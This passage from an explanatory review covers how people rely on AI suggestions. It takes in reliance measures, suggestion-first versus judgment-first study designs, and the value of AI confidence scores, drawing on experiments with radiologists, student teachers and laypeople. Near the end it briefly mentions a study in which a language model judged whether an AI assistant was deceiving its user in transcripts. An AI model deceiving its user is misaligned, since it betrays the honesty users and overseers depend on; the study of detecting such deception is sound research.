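*log(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) = s × ability − difficulty*

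Each person has an ability, and each photograph has a difficulty and a value *s*, which describes how sharply it separates skilled people from less skilled ones. With an ability of 1, an *s* of 1 and a difficulty of 0.6, the log-odds are 0.4, a 60% chance of being right. The order of the photographs was random, so each photograph appeared without the AI for some participants (typically 15) and with it for others (typically 45). The answers given without the AI therefore show each photograph's difficulty and, with 64 such answers per person, each person's ability.

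The model also estimates how confident the person would have been. It treats confidence as a noisy reading of θ, with a separate amount of noise for each person and separate cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence.

The next step is to calculate *q*, the chance that the person would have given the AI's answer anyway. If the AI is right, *q* is θ. If the AI is wrong, the person would have had to make the same mistake. The model assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly across the other 15 categories, so in this case *q* is (1 − θ) ÷ 15. For the person with a 60% chance of being right, *q* is 60% when the AI is right and less than 3% when it is wrong.

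Finally, the model assumes that people keep their own answer if the AI agrees with it, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with probability α. Their rate of agreement with the AI is then

*agreement = q + (1 − q) × α*

Suppose people like this one give the AI's answer 90% of the time on photographs that it gets right, and would have given the same answer 60% of the time without seeing the suggestion. The other 30 percentage points come from the 40% of cases where they would have disagreed with the AI, so α is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. This estimates the switch rate without recording anyone's first answer.

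The model allows α to vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's version, but not with whether the AI is right. If people can spot AI errors in a way that neither their own confidence nor the AI's reflects, the model won't capture that ability.

### Checking the model against recorded first answers

Tejeda and colleagues tested these estimates by running the same task with another 75 people in a judgment-first design, which let them count the switches directly.

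The estimated and observed switch rates showed the same patterns, though their sizes differed somewhat. People adopted more suggestions when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when they worked with a more accurate version of it. Final accuracy with the three versions of the AI was also similar, at 57%, 62% and 68% in the suggestion-first experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the judgment-first experiment.

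This is good evidence that the model gets the direction of these effects right, but weaker evidence for any particular number, because the researchers judged the match by its overall pattern and the two experiments had different participants. The check also depends on the assumption that people rely on the AI in similar ways whether or not they have answered first, a question for the next section.

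The researchers also tested the model by repeatedly fitting it to nine tenths of the suggestion-first data and predicting the rest. The predictions matched the main trends but somewhat underestimated how much the AI improved people's answers. One reason might be that participants could see every category the AI considered likely, while in the model they can adopt only its top choice. Someone who took the AI's second choice would therefore look like someone who had ignored the AI.

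The assumption about wrong answers could cause the opposite error. If a blurred dog looks like a bear to both people and the AI, many people will answer "bear" without any influence from the AI, and the model will count most of them as having followed it. Chance matches on a wrong answer are rare with 16 categories, but with only two, every wrong human answer matches the AI's whenever the AI is wrong, so the estimates depend much more on an accurate θ.

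To assess how good people's reliance was, the researchers then drew switching policies at random and used the model to calculate the accuracy each would have produced. The average participant's policy did better than 97% of the random policies with the weakest AI, 87% with the middle one and 92% with the strongest. Beating random policies is an easier test than coming close to the best one, so these results are not necessarily better than those of Zonca and colleagues. The conditions were also favourable, since people are good at recognizing everyday objects and participants received feedback after every answer.

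### Using a no-AI group instead

A simpler substitute, which Berger and colleagues used for four of their ten datasets, is to compare people who work with the AI with a no-AI group on the same items. If researchers assign people to the two groups at random, the no-AI group's rate of agreement with the AI can take the place of *q*, and we can rearrange the formula:

*adoption rate = 1 − (disagreement with the AI in the AI group ÷ disagreement in the no-AI group)*

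In a hypothetical study, one group of 100 people reads X-rays without the AI and another group of 100 reads them with it. On an X-ray that the AI reads correctly, 40 people are wrong without the AI and 10 are wrong with it. The AI group makes three quarters fewer errors, so relative AI reliance is 75%. On an X-ray that the AI gets wrong, 50 people are right without the AI and 35 with it, so relative self-reliance is 35 ÷ 50, or 70%. For a whole set of X-rays, we would add up the counts separately for those the AI got right and those it got wrong, then calculate each ratio once from the totals.

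Separating the two kinds of X-rays is important because, as Tejeda and colleagues point out, the overall difference in accuracy between people with and without help depends directly on how accurate the AI is. One group could gain more than another just because it had a better AI, even if both used the suggestions in the same way.

This method can't identify reliance in individual decisions. Of the 90 people who read the first X-ray correctly with the AI's help, about 60 would have done so anyway and 30 followed the suggestion, but we can't tell from the data who belongs to which group. We can only say that there is a one in three chance that the AI changed any one person's answer. A hospital could use the method to find out whether its radiologists tend to overrely on an AI, but not whether a particular radiologist did so on a particular scan.

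Even the group figure depends on the assumption that nobody abandons an answer because the AI agrees with it. Suppose five of the 60 people who would have been right alone changed their minds, and 35 of the other 40 adopted the suggestion. We would still count 90 right answers, but the true adoption rate would be 88% instead of 75%. Clinicians sometimes abandoned answers that the AI agreed with in the X-ray study described earlier. Without the assumption, we can still say that the AI raised agreement by 30 percentage points, but not how many people switched to its suggestion and how many switched away from it.

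The estimate is also unstable when people and the AI usually agree. If only five of 100 people in the no-AI group disagree with the AI, one more or one fewer person disagreeing in an AI group of the same size changes the estimated adoption rate by 20 percentage points. Researchers can reduce this problem with larger groups or more items.

The method has an advantage over recording first answers because people can work with the AI exactly as they would in practice. It also doesn't assume, as the model does, that they form their own opinion before looking at the suggestion. A busy doctor might look at the AI's answer and never form one. But the model can use information about each person's ability and each item's difficulty to estimate how individuals differ, although its results for a single decision are only probabilities.

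### What studies report

Researchers haven't settled on a standard measure. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 a rate of overreliance and eight a rate of underreliance. Ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Eight reported agreement rates and eight reported switch rates.

Raees and Papangelis trace the two relative ratios to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues, and their use has spread quickly since then. Studies mostly use them instead of the older measures, and only two studies in the review's list of measures appear under both overreliance and relative AI reliance. Comparing a study from one group with a study from the other would require recalculating the results from the raw data, because the percentages have different denominators.

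Many of the studies also asked people how much they trusted the AI. Raees and Papangelis argue that these answers can't replace a measure of behaviour, since trust is an attitude and reliance is something people do. Someone might trust a system mainly because it tends to agree with them, or might distrust it but have to use it anyway.

Twenty of the 22 studies used participants without expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. More studies measured overreliance than underreliance, although both reduce accuracy. The measures also assume that each suggestion is either right or wrong. A long chatbot answer can be partly right and partly wrong, and a person might keep only part of it. Such a case wouldn't fit any of the eight patterns in the table.

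### When the AI favours one answer

Two AIs with the same accuracy can produce very different reliance ratios. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people in the UK decided from lists of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The study used a judgment-first design, and everyone diagnosed 60 patients with each of two AIs.

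The researchers trained one AI on equal numbers of patients with each disease and the other on data with class imbalance, meaning that some answers were much rarer than others. About 90% of the second AI's training cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers selected 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each AI so that participants saw two AIs with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors.

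With the balanced AI, average relative AI reliance was 55% and average relative self-reliance was 58%. With the unbalanced AI, they were 12% and 75%. Relative self-reliance was higher with the unbalanced AI because people rejected most of its suggestions, right or wrong, not because they were better at spotting its errors. They gave up right answers for wrong suggestions 25% of the time and adopted correct suggestions only 12% of the time, so they did worse than if they had accepted suggestions at random.

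von Felten and colleagues think that participants noticed the AI's bias and stopped relying on it, even when it was right. The instructions might also explain part of the result. They described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, but the researchers had generated as many dengue cases as colds. A participant who believed the instructions had a good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue, and many of the unbalanced AI's correct suggestions were probably of this kind. The low ratio may then say as much about which suggestions were correct as about how people treat a biased AI.

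The experiment also shows a weakness of recorded first answers. As participants worked through the cases, those with the unbalanced AI became more likely to answer "dengue" before seeing its suggestion, while those with the balanced AI became less likely to. The researchers added this analysis after registering their plan, so it needs confirmation, but it suggests that people can adopt an AI's tendencies in their first answers. The ratios don't capture this influence because they count each first answer as the person's own. A separate no-AI group doesn't have this problem, because its members have never seen the AI's suggestions.

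Selecting equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions gave the researchers enough AI errors to calculate relative self-reliance, but it also understated the accuracy of the two AIs, which were right 82% and 73% of the time on their test data. People who see an AI fail on half of the cases may rely on it less than they would in ordinary use.

### Measuring influence

In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues propose measuring how much the AI changed people's decisions and whether it changed them for the better. They applied their measures to four medical studies, covering MRI scans, heart traces, X-rays and endoscopy, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions.

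The influence index is people's agreement with the AI after they see its suggestion minus their agreement before. The student agreed with the AI on 9 of 20 X-rays at first and on 17 at the end, an increase of 40 percentage points. The actual index measures agreement using inter-rater reliability, a family of measures that usually discount matches expected by chance.

Several of the other measures are easy to calculate from the student's counts.

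| Measure | What it compares | The student |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance strength | changed answers ÷ all suggestions | 8/20 = 40% |
| Dominance orientation | (changes to right − changes to wrong) ÷ all changes | (5 − 3)/8 = 0.25 |
| AI decision impact | odds of being right with the AI ÷ odds of being right alone | 1.56 |
| Number needed of decisions | decisions with the AI for each error avoided | 10 |
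| Automation bias | odds of N100 ÷ odds of N101 | 3.35 |
| Self-anchoring bias | odds of N010 ÷ odds of N011 | 0.33 |

The odds in the last two rows are the count divided by the number of all other cases. Automation bias above 1 means people abandoned a right answer more often than they kept it when the AI was wrong. Self-anchoring bias above 1 means people kept a wrong answer more often than they abandoned it when the AI was right.

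Campagner and colleagues prefer measures like these partly because relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance use only some of the cases, which makes them less precise. But including all the cases adds little information here, because the student's automation bias of 3.35 still depends on the same four X-rays. If she had kept one more right answer, her automation bias would have been 1.

The names "automation bias" and "self-anchoring bias" suggest causes, but the counts only record what people did. A clinician who keeps a wrong answer may be too attached to it, or may have had a sensible reason to doubt the AI on that scan. The framework also calls adopting a correct suggestion "beneficial over-reliance", which here counts as appropriate reliance. It treats deference strength as another name for the switch fraction, but divides by all suggestions instead of only the contradicting ones,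 which gives 40% instead of 73% for the student.

In the four medical studies, final decisions matched the AI's up to 81% of the time. The influence index was much lower, reaching at most 0.27, for the X-rays. The two figures are on different scales, so we can't subtract them, but the contrast suggests that much of the agreement existed before the clinicians saw the AI's answer.

For the MRI scans, self-anchoring bias was 6.94. If this figure comes from the pooled counts, relative AI reliance was roughly 13% or slightly more, so clinicians who were wrong at first rejected the AI's correct answer more than four times out of five. An agreement rate alone would not have shown this, because it also counts the scans that the clinicians and the AI read the same way from the start.

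## Showing the suggestion before or after the person's own answer

Tejeda and colleagues found similar final accuracy whether people saw the AI's suggestion before or after giving their own answer. But some other experiments have found a difference, and there are good reasons to expect one.

### Anchoring and commitment

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one considers. In a suggestion-first design, the AI's answer can become the anchor. A doctor who reads "no fracture" before she studies an X-ray may stop looking sooner than she would have on her own and miss a faint fracture line.

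In a judgment-first design, her own answer can have the same effect. Once she has recorded "fracture", she may feel committed to it and refuse a correct suggestion. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) collect several reasons for this from earlier psychology. People dislike abandoning work they have done, they favour evidence for what they already believe, and reopening a finished analysis takes effort. They also tend to feel more regret when they have reversed a decision, even if the reversal improved the outcome. In *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Milano-Bicocca, Introzzi suggests that both effects might be one "who-comes-first" phenomenon, in which people anchor on the first answer given, whether it is theirs or the adviser's.

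Answering first might also help people for reasons other than stubbornness. Yan (2026) points out in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* that someone who has already chosen an answer and a reason for it can compare them with the AI's recommendation, which may make errors easier to notice.

All of these explanations predict that people will follow the AI more when they see its suggestion first, whether the AI is right or wrong. Comparing the two designs therefore can't show whether seeing the suggestion early made one group follow the AI more or answering first made the other group follow it less. Adding a group without AI can help. If people who see wrong suggestions first do worse than people without AI, the suggestions have misled them. If people who answer first gain nothing from correct suggestions, they are refusing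 useful help.

### Protection against wrong suggestions

Yan randomly assigned 240 student teachers at a Chinese university to a judgment-first group, a suggestion-first group or a no-AI group. For each of 12 classroom scenarios, they chose one of four teaching plans and one of four reasons. An answer counted as right only if both choices matched those of an expert panel. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and completed tasks. The panel considered silence alone weak evidence of low engagement, while the misleading AI recommendation treated the silence as a problem and emphasized calling on students at random.

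GPT-4 drafted the recommendations, and Yan edited them so that each scenario had a correct version and a misleading one with a single central error. Everyone in the two AI groups saw six correct and six misleading recommendations and received no feedback. Both groups answered twice, so the judgment-first group didn't have the advantage of an extra attempt. Its members answered before and after reading the recommendation, while those in the suggestion-first group answered after reading it, reread the scenario and could then revise their answers.

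Among the 218 participants left after exclusions, the judgment-first group was right 53.5% of the time when the recommendation was misleading, compared with 37.3% for the suggestion-first group. The suggestion-first group copied both the misleading plan and its reason 46.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the judgment-first group. When the recommendation was correct, the judgment-first group was right 65.2% of the time and the suggestion-first group 66.2%. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.60 to 1.13, so answering first could still reduce accuracy considerably when the AI is right.

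When the recommendations were misleading, participants who saw them before answering did worse than the no-AI group, while those who answered first did about as well as that group. With correct recommendations, both AI groups did better than the no-AI group. So the early suggestions probably did mislead people, and answering first didn't stop them from accepting help. The comparison with the no-AI group is less well controlled than the one between the two AI groups, because the no-AI group received a prompt to reread each scenario and the judgment-first group didn't.

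People in the judgment-first group also changed their minds fairly often. They corrected a wrong answer in 19.5% of cases with a correct recommendation, and abandoned a right answer in 10.3% of cases with a misleading one. Some people must also have changed their answers against the recommendation, perhaps because they thought about the scenario again. If nobody had, first answers would have been right 46% of the time before correct recommendations and 64% of the time before misleading ones. These two figures should have been about equal, because participants hadn't seen the recommendations yet and about half of them received the correct version for any given scenario.

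In an older experiment, answering first appears to help even more, but mostly because of when the researchers measured accuracy. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to rate the probability of guilt in three fictional criminal cases as high, medium or low, based on witness testimony. A fictitious AI also assessed the cases and was wrong about the third. One group answered first without the AI's assessment on the screen and then with it, and the other group did the reverse.

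In the third case, 66.2% of the judgment-first group were right when they answered without the AI on the screen, compared with 36.8% of the suggestion-first group. But only the suggestion-first group had already seen the AI's assessment, so the gap shows that a wrong assessment does harm, not that the order matters. After the judgment-first group saw the assessment, 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% of the suggestion-first group with the assessment on the screen, a difference that was not statistically significant.

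Only 10 people in the judgment-first group and 15 in the suggestion-first group accepted the AI's wrong assessment, while 67 of the 150 participants chose "medium", which counted as wrong. The error mostly made people unsure, even after they had stated their own opinion. In a second experiment with 260 people and a scale from 0 to 100, Agudo and colleagues again found that judgments made before seeing a wrong assessment were more accurate than judgments made after. This result has the same limitation.

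Agudo and colleagues modelled their task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment and then confirm or modify it, without recording their own judgment first. They disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, though some might have reached the same assessment without seeing the system's.

### Reluctance to change an answer

Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence value for every finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw this information from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

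The eight radiologists who answered first made 10,560 decisions and changed only 70 of them after seeing the AI's answer. They switched in about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. This suggests strong commitment to their first answers, though some of the refusals were sensible. The AI was 94% accurate, but only 7% of the findings were present, so always answering "absent" would have been 93% accurate. When the AI marked a finding, it was present only 52% of the time, so a radiologist who had looked for it and seen nothing had good reason to ignore the AI's mark.

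The radiologists' refusals to change their answers are harder to defend when they had reported a finding that the AI hadn't marked. Only 39% of all the findings this group reported were present according to the reference panel, yet the radiologists withdrew just 18 of those the AI hadn't marked. The panel may have been wrong about some of these findings, because the researchers had deliberately chosen many X-rays on which experts disagreed.

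Veterinary radiologists who saw the AI's output first reported 71% of the findings it marked, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The difference came almost entirely from findings that were not critical to the animal's health, where the rates were 76% and 65%. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%, perhaps because radiologists examine these more carefully whatever the AI shows.

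To isolate the triangle's influence, Fogliato and colleagues compared findings just above and just below the 60% cut-off. A finding with 59% confidence is almost as likely to be present as one with 61%, but only the second has a triangle. If radiologists report the second much more often, the triangle is a likely reason. The estimated jump in reporting at the cut-off was 24 percentage points for the suggestion-first group and 11 for the judgment-first group. Some of the 11 points probably reflect differences between the findings, because the judgment-first group added only 47 findings with triangles after seeing the AI's suggestions, about 4% of those the AI had marked. Both groups saw the same X-rays, so the 13-point gap between them is better evidence of influence than either jump alone.

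The additional influence both helped and harmed accuracy. On the findings experts were least likely to disagree about, the suggestion-first group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right, and the judgment-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the suggestion-first group was right 62% of the time and the judgment-first group 66%. Overall accuracy was 91% for the suggestion-first group and 90% for the judgment-first group. With only 19 radiologists, none of these differences is reliable by itself.

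Answering first also didn't take longer. Radiologists averaged 189 seconds per X-ray in the suggestion-first group and 191 in the judgment-first group, though individual speeds varied so much that a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. If early suggestions had made radiologists examine the X-rays less, we would expect the suggestion-first group to finish sooner. Radiologists in that group were also more likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, and they rated its help as more useful. They may have taken its output more seriously while still examining the X-rays just as much.

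People without expertise can be much more willing to change their answers. In Introzzi's experiment, about 40 people in the UK estimated the asking prices of London homes from photographs and descriptions. They priced 20 homes alone, then 20 with AI advice shown before their own estimate and 20 with it shown after. The advice came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an AI model that can interpret images, and consisted of an estimate with a short list of reasons. About half of the participants, chosen at random, started with each order.

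| | Average error | Average distance from the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | £125,411 | £128,771 |
| Suggestion-first | £84,802 | £39,241 |
| Judgment-first, final answer | £79,004 | £44,342 |
| AI alone | £66,250 | – |

Neither difference between the two orders was statistically significant. In the judgment-first condition, people's first estimates were off by £125,117 on average, and they still reduced that error by more than a third after stating a price. The results don't prove that the orders are equivalent, but they make strong commitment to a first answer unlikely in this task. People may find it easier to adjust a price than to declare their first answer wrong.

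Introzzi also divided the participants into five groups with similar patterns of error. One group had an average error of £68,757 when they answered first and £106,300 when they saw the suggestion first, while another group did better when they saw the suggestion first. The best order may depend on the person. But each average covers only 20 homes, and a method that sorts people into groups will produce groups even when the differences between people are due to chance.

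### Showing the suggestion only after a disagreement

A study can show the AI's answer only when it contradicts the person's, as *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* did, so that people answer fewer questions twice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this design in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* with 86 people recruited online in Germany, who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. Participants knew that it could be wrong, but not how often.

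Each participant judged 40 pairs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer shown from the start, and 40 where they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. Final accuracy was 92.3% when the AI's answer was shown from the start and 93.2% when it was shown only after a disagreement. Both were better than working without AI, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

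We calculated accuracy for right and wrong suggestions from the shares of each kind of decision that Kokje and colleagues report. When the AI was right, participants were right on 94.0% of pairs in the suggestion-first design and 95.7% with the disagreement rule. When it was wrong, they were right on 71.7% and 62.4%, respectively. Both differences were statistically significant. Answering first made people benefit more from the AI's correct answers and suffer more from its errors, which is the opposite of what anchoring and commitment would predict.

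On the pairs that the AI got wrong, 74.4% of people's first answers were right. People in the suggestion-first design were right almost as often, so seeing a wrong answer from the start seems to have done little harm. With the disagreement rule, people who were right at first gave up their answer 16% of the time when the AI contradicted them, which accounts for the drop in accuracy from 74.4% to 62.4%.

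Kokje and colleagues offer a different explanation. In about a quarter of the cases where the AI was wrong, participants had made the same mistake by themselves, so they never saw a disagreement or got a second chance. Without these cases, the disagreement rule does better than the suggestion-first design. But the comparison over all pairs is fairer, because leaving these cases out removes people's own mistakes only from the disagreement condition. People in the suggestion-first design presumably made many of the same mistakes, which still count against them.

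A message that appears only after a disagreement may be more persuasive than an answer that appears every time, because it marks the pair as doubtful. If so, the result applies to the disagreement rule and not to judgment-first designs in general. Each participant also saw only three wrong AI answers in each block of 40 pairs. The rule did work as intended in practice, since people had to answer a second time on only about 15% of pairs.

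In another of their experiments, 80 people could request the AI's answer instead of always seeing it, and they did so on 26.5% of pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when they saw every answer. They did slightly worse when the AI was right, because they sometimes didn't ask for help they needed, and somewhat better when it was wrong, though that improvement could be due to chance. They were more likely to follow an answer they had requested than one that appeared automatically. A third experiment, with 77 people, delayed only a similarity score and showed the AI's answer in both conditions, so it doesn't compare showing that answer before and after people gave their own.

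### Placing the AI before or after other evidence

Order can also matter when the AI is one source among several. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people in the US four products from Amazon, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews. Half of the summaries and review sets were positive and half negative. Participants rated each product after reading its description, after the first source and after the second.

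An AI summary moved people's attitudes by an estimated 0.89 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by 0.39 points when they read it afterward. The reviews had a similar influence whether people read them before or after the summary. Negative summaries moved people more than positive ones, especially when people read the summary first.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but a summary also contains less new information for someone who has just read the reviews, while reviews can add details that a summary leaves out. Everyone had rated the product before seeing either source, so the experiment doesn't compare people who had stated an opinion with people who hadn't. And since a dog leash has no correct rating, we can't tell whether the greater influence improved or worsened people's judgments.

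Participants often did not recognize this influence. The AI summary changed their opinion more than the reviews did in about 28% of cases, but they ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 16%.

### Measured effects and inferred causes

None of these experiments measured whether an early suggestion cuts short people's own search. That would require recording what they examine, for example by tracking eye movements or noting which parts of an image they enlarge. Fogliato and colleagues recorded total time, which is a rough substitute. The experiments also did not separate the effect of committing to an answer from the effect of the order. An experiment could ask one group to form an opinion silently and another to record it, then compare how often each accepts the same advice.

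Yan states that the experiment did not measure anchoring, confirmation bias or the ability to notice conflicts. Agudo and colleagues and Kokje and colleagues infer such processes from accuracy and agreement. Introzzi uses the term "anchoring distance" for the gap between a person's estimate and the AI's, but acknowledges that the two can be close without any influence. Wang and colleagues measured influence more directly by recording opinions just before and after each source, and Fogliato and colleagues did so by using the jump at the cut-off. Both methods measure how much people's judgments changed, but they don't explain why.

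### Why the results differ

Each pair of figures in the table below gives the result for the suggestion-first design, then the judgment-first design. The figures are percentages of correct answers unless the table gives another unit.

| Study | People and task | AI accuracy | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 148 student teachers, classroom scenarios | 50%, by design | 66 / 65 | 37 / 54 | 52 / 59 |
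| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 150 laypeople, criminal cases | 67%, by design | no fair comparison | 34 / 43 | – |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists, X-rays of dogs | 94% | 96 / 94 (clearest findings) | 62 / 66 (clearest findings) | 91 / 90 |
| Kokje and colleagues, disagreement rule | 86 laypeople, face pairs | 92.5% | 94 / 96 | 72 / 62 | 92 / 93 |
| Tejeda and colleagues | 60 and 75 laypeople, distorted photographs | three versions | – | – | 57, 62, 68 / 56, 61, 65 |
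| Introzzi | about 40 laypeople, house prices | average error £66,250 | – | – | error £84,802 / £79,004 |
| Wang and colleagues | 278 laypeople, product ratings | no right answers | – | – | summary moved ratings 0.89 if first, 0.39 if second |

Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Agudo and colleagues describe one by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. People in that experiment were most accurate when they answered before seeing the algorithm's assessment. Fogliato and colleagues call the gain in that research marginal, and mention an earlier experiment of their own in a similar setting that found no difference. In an experiment by Buçinca and others on choosing healthier ingredients, people who answered first were less likely to follow wrong suggestions.

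Some of the results seem to conflict only because the AI's error rate differed greatly between studies. In Yan's study, half of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and the judgment-first group had an overall advantage of almost eight points. If the AI had been right on 90% of the scenarios, and people had responded to right and wrong recommendations as they did in the study, the advantage would have been less than one point. An experiment with an accurate AI can therefore find no overall difference even if the order strongly affects how people respond to its errors.

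People may also respond differently to common errors than to rare ones. In Agudo and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. Yan's participants saw as many wrong recommendations as right ones, but they got no feedback and may not have realized how often the AI was wrong. Either experiment's results could change in ordinary use, where people see a system succeed or fail over months.

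Expertise could explain why the radiologists so rarely changed their answers. They do this work every day and can judge whether the AI has marked something real, while someone guessing the price of a flat in London has little reason to stick to a first guess. In the face-matching experiment, people switched in 44% of disagreements, compared with about 5% for the radiologists. But the tasks also differ in other ways. The radiologists had to reconsider up to 33 findings on each image, and many of the AI's marks were wrong. A fair test would be to give experts and beginners the same cases and the same AI.

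The time needed to revisit a case might also affect whether people reconsider their first answer. Returning to one pair of faces takes a few seconds, but reopening a whole X-ray takes much longer, so a busy radiologist may decide not to do it for a doubtful mark. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in total time between the two orders, which could mean that answering first takes little extra time or that people who answered first gave little attention to the AI's output afterward.

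### An example in which the better order changes

Suppose a hospital tests both orders. When the AI is right, its doctors are right 92% of the time if they see the suggestion first and 88% if they answer first. When the AI is wrong, they are right 40% and 56% of the time. Showing the suggestion first therefore gains 4 points on correct suggestions and loses 16 points on wrong ones. If p is the share of cases that the AI gets right, then

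*advantage of suggestion-first = p × 4 − (1 − p) × 16*

The advantage is zero when p is 16 ÷ (4 + 16), or 80%.

| AI accuracy | Suggestion-first | Judgment-first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| 70% | 76.4% | 78.4% |
| 80% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 90% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| 95% | 89.4% | 86.4% |

The doctors should answer first if the AI is right 70% of the time, but see its suggestion first if it is right 90% of the time, because the errors that answering first would prevent are then rare. At 90% and above, the AI alone is more accurate than either design.

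By the same calculation, Yan's published raw percentages imply that answering first would be better unless the AI is right more than about 94% of the time. But Yan's statistical model, which adjusts for participants' performance before the experiment, suggests that answering first lowers accuracy by roughly 4.5 points instead of one when the recommendation is correct. The break-even point then falls to about 78%. It would be about 57% at one end of the model's 95% interval, and at the other end, answering first would be better however accurate the AI is.

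Based on figures from Fogliato and colleagues, having people answer before they see the suggestion is better only when the AI is right less than about 67% of the time, though this threshold is very uncertain. The disagreement rule that Kokje and colleagues tested is instead better than the suggestion-first design only when the AI is right more than about 85% of the time.

These calculations assume that a more accurate AI would not change how people respond to correct or incorrect suggestions. But people follow more accurate systems more closely, and the errors that remain in a better system may be harder to notice. A hospital that replaced its AI with a better one would have to measure both pairs of percentages again before deciding which order to use.

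## What is shown with the suggestion and what the person must do

Besides the order of the steps, a hospital can change what its doctors see alongside the AI's answer, what they must do before accepting it, and what they gain by checking it.

### Confidence scores

Many AI systems give each answer a confidence score, such as "no fracture, 92%". The score can help a doctor decide which suggestions to accept, but only if it tends to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. This tendency is the AI's metacognitive sensitivity. One measure of it is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't help in spotting errors, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

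*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) shows why sensitivity helps even when the AI's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a person has to choose one of four colours and is right 55% of the time, while the AI is right 66% of the time. If the AI's scores are uninformative, her best strategy is to copy it every time and be right 66% of the time. If the scores separate its right and wrong answers perfectly, she can copy the right ones and answer the rest herself, which raises her accuracy to 66% + (34% × 55%), or about 85%. With the same perfect separation, even an AI that is right only 55% of the time would bring her to about 80%, so she would do better with it than with a more accurate AI whose scores are uninformative.

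Real scores overlap. Li and Steyvers assume that the log-odds of the scores form one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones. The distance between the curves, in standard deviations, is *d*, and the AUC is Φ(d ÷ √2), where Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a value. The person should follow the AI when its score implies a better chance of being right than her own. If *h* is her accuracy and *m* is the AI's, then

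*final accuracy = h × [m × Φ(r) + (1 − m) × Φ(r + d)] + m × [1 − Φ(r)]*

*r = [log-odds(h) − log-odds(m)] ÷ d − d ÷ 2*

Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that score too low for the person to follow, and Φ(r + d) is the corresponding share of its wrong answers. For a person who is right 53% of the time, with an AI that is right 66% of the time and has an AUC of 0.89, these shares are 12% and 71%. She follows the AI and is right in 58% of cases. She answers 32% of cases herself and gets 53% of those right, which adds 17 percentage points and brings her accuracy to 75%.

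Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people in the US, who watched coloured dots move down a screen for three seconds and chose the most common of four colours. Participants answered, rated their confidence, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and could then revise their own answer and rating. After each of the 100 trials, they learned the right answer. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five AIs. The last column below shows the formula's result for each group's accuracy before advice.

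| AI accuracy | AI sensitivity (AUC) | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

With AI accuracy fixed at 66%, people's final accuracy rose from 67% to 78% as the AI's sensitivity rose from 0.5 to 0.99. Differences in skill can't explain this, because the groups with the most sensitive AIs were slightly less accurate at the start. An AI that was right only 55% of the time also helped people more than the three AIs that were right 66% of the time but had lower sensitivity. These differences were statistically significant, although each group had only 21 to 23 people.

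People came within a few points of the formula. They did better than participants in the experiments by Zonca and colleagues, who made far too little use of the adviser's confidence. But the formula treats every trial as equally hard for the person. People often know when they are guessing, so a perfect decision-maker could score higher than the last column shows.

Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, so we can only infer that a sensitive AI would help as much when the suggestion comes first. A doctor who sees "no fracture, 97%" before studying an X-ray might not form an opinion to compare with it. Participants could also learn what the scores meant because they were told the right answer after every decision, which few workplaces do.

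Developers can't always provide scores this informative. They can often improve an overconfident AI's calibration by rescaling its scores, for example by turning every 95% into 80%, but this leaves sensitivity unchanged because the scores stay in the same order. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's language model GPT-5-mini judge whether an AI assistant was deceiving its user in 306 transcripts. It was right on 77% of them, but its confidence had an AUC of about 0.5 however the researchers calculated that confidence. On such a task, the scores wouldn't help people find the AI's errors.

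### Making people stop and think

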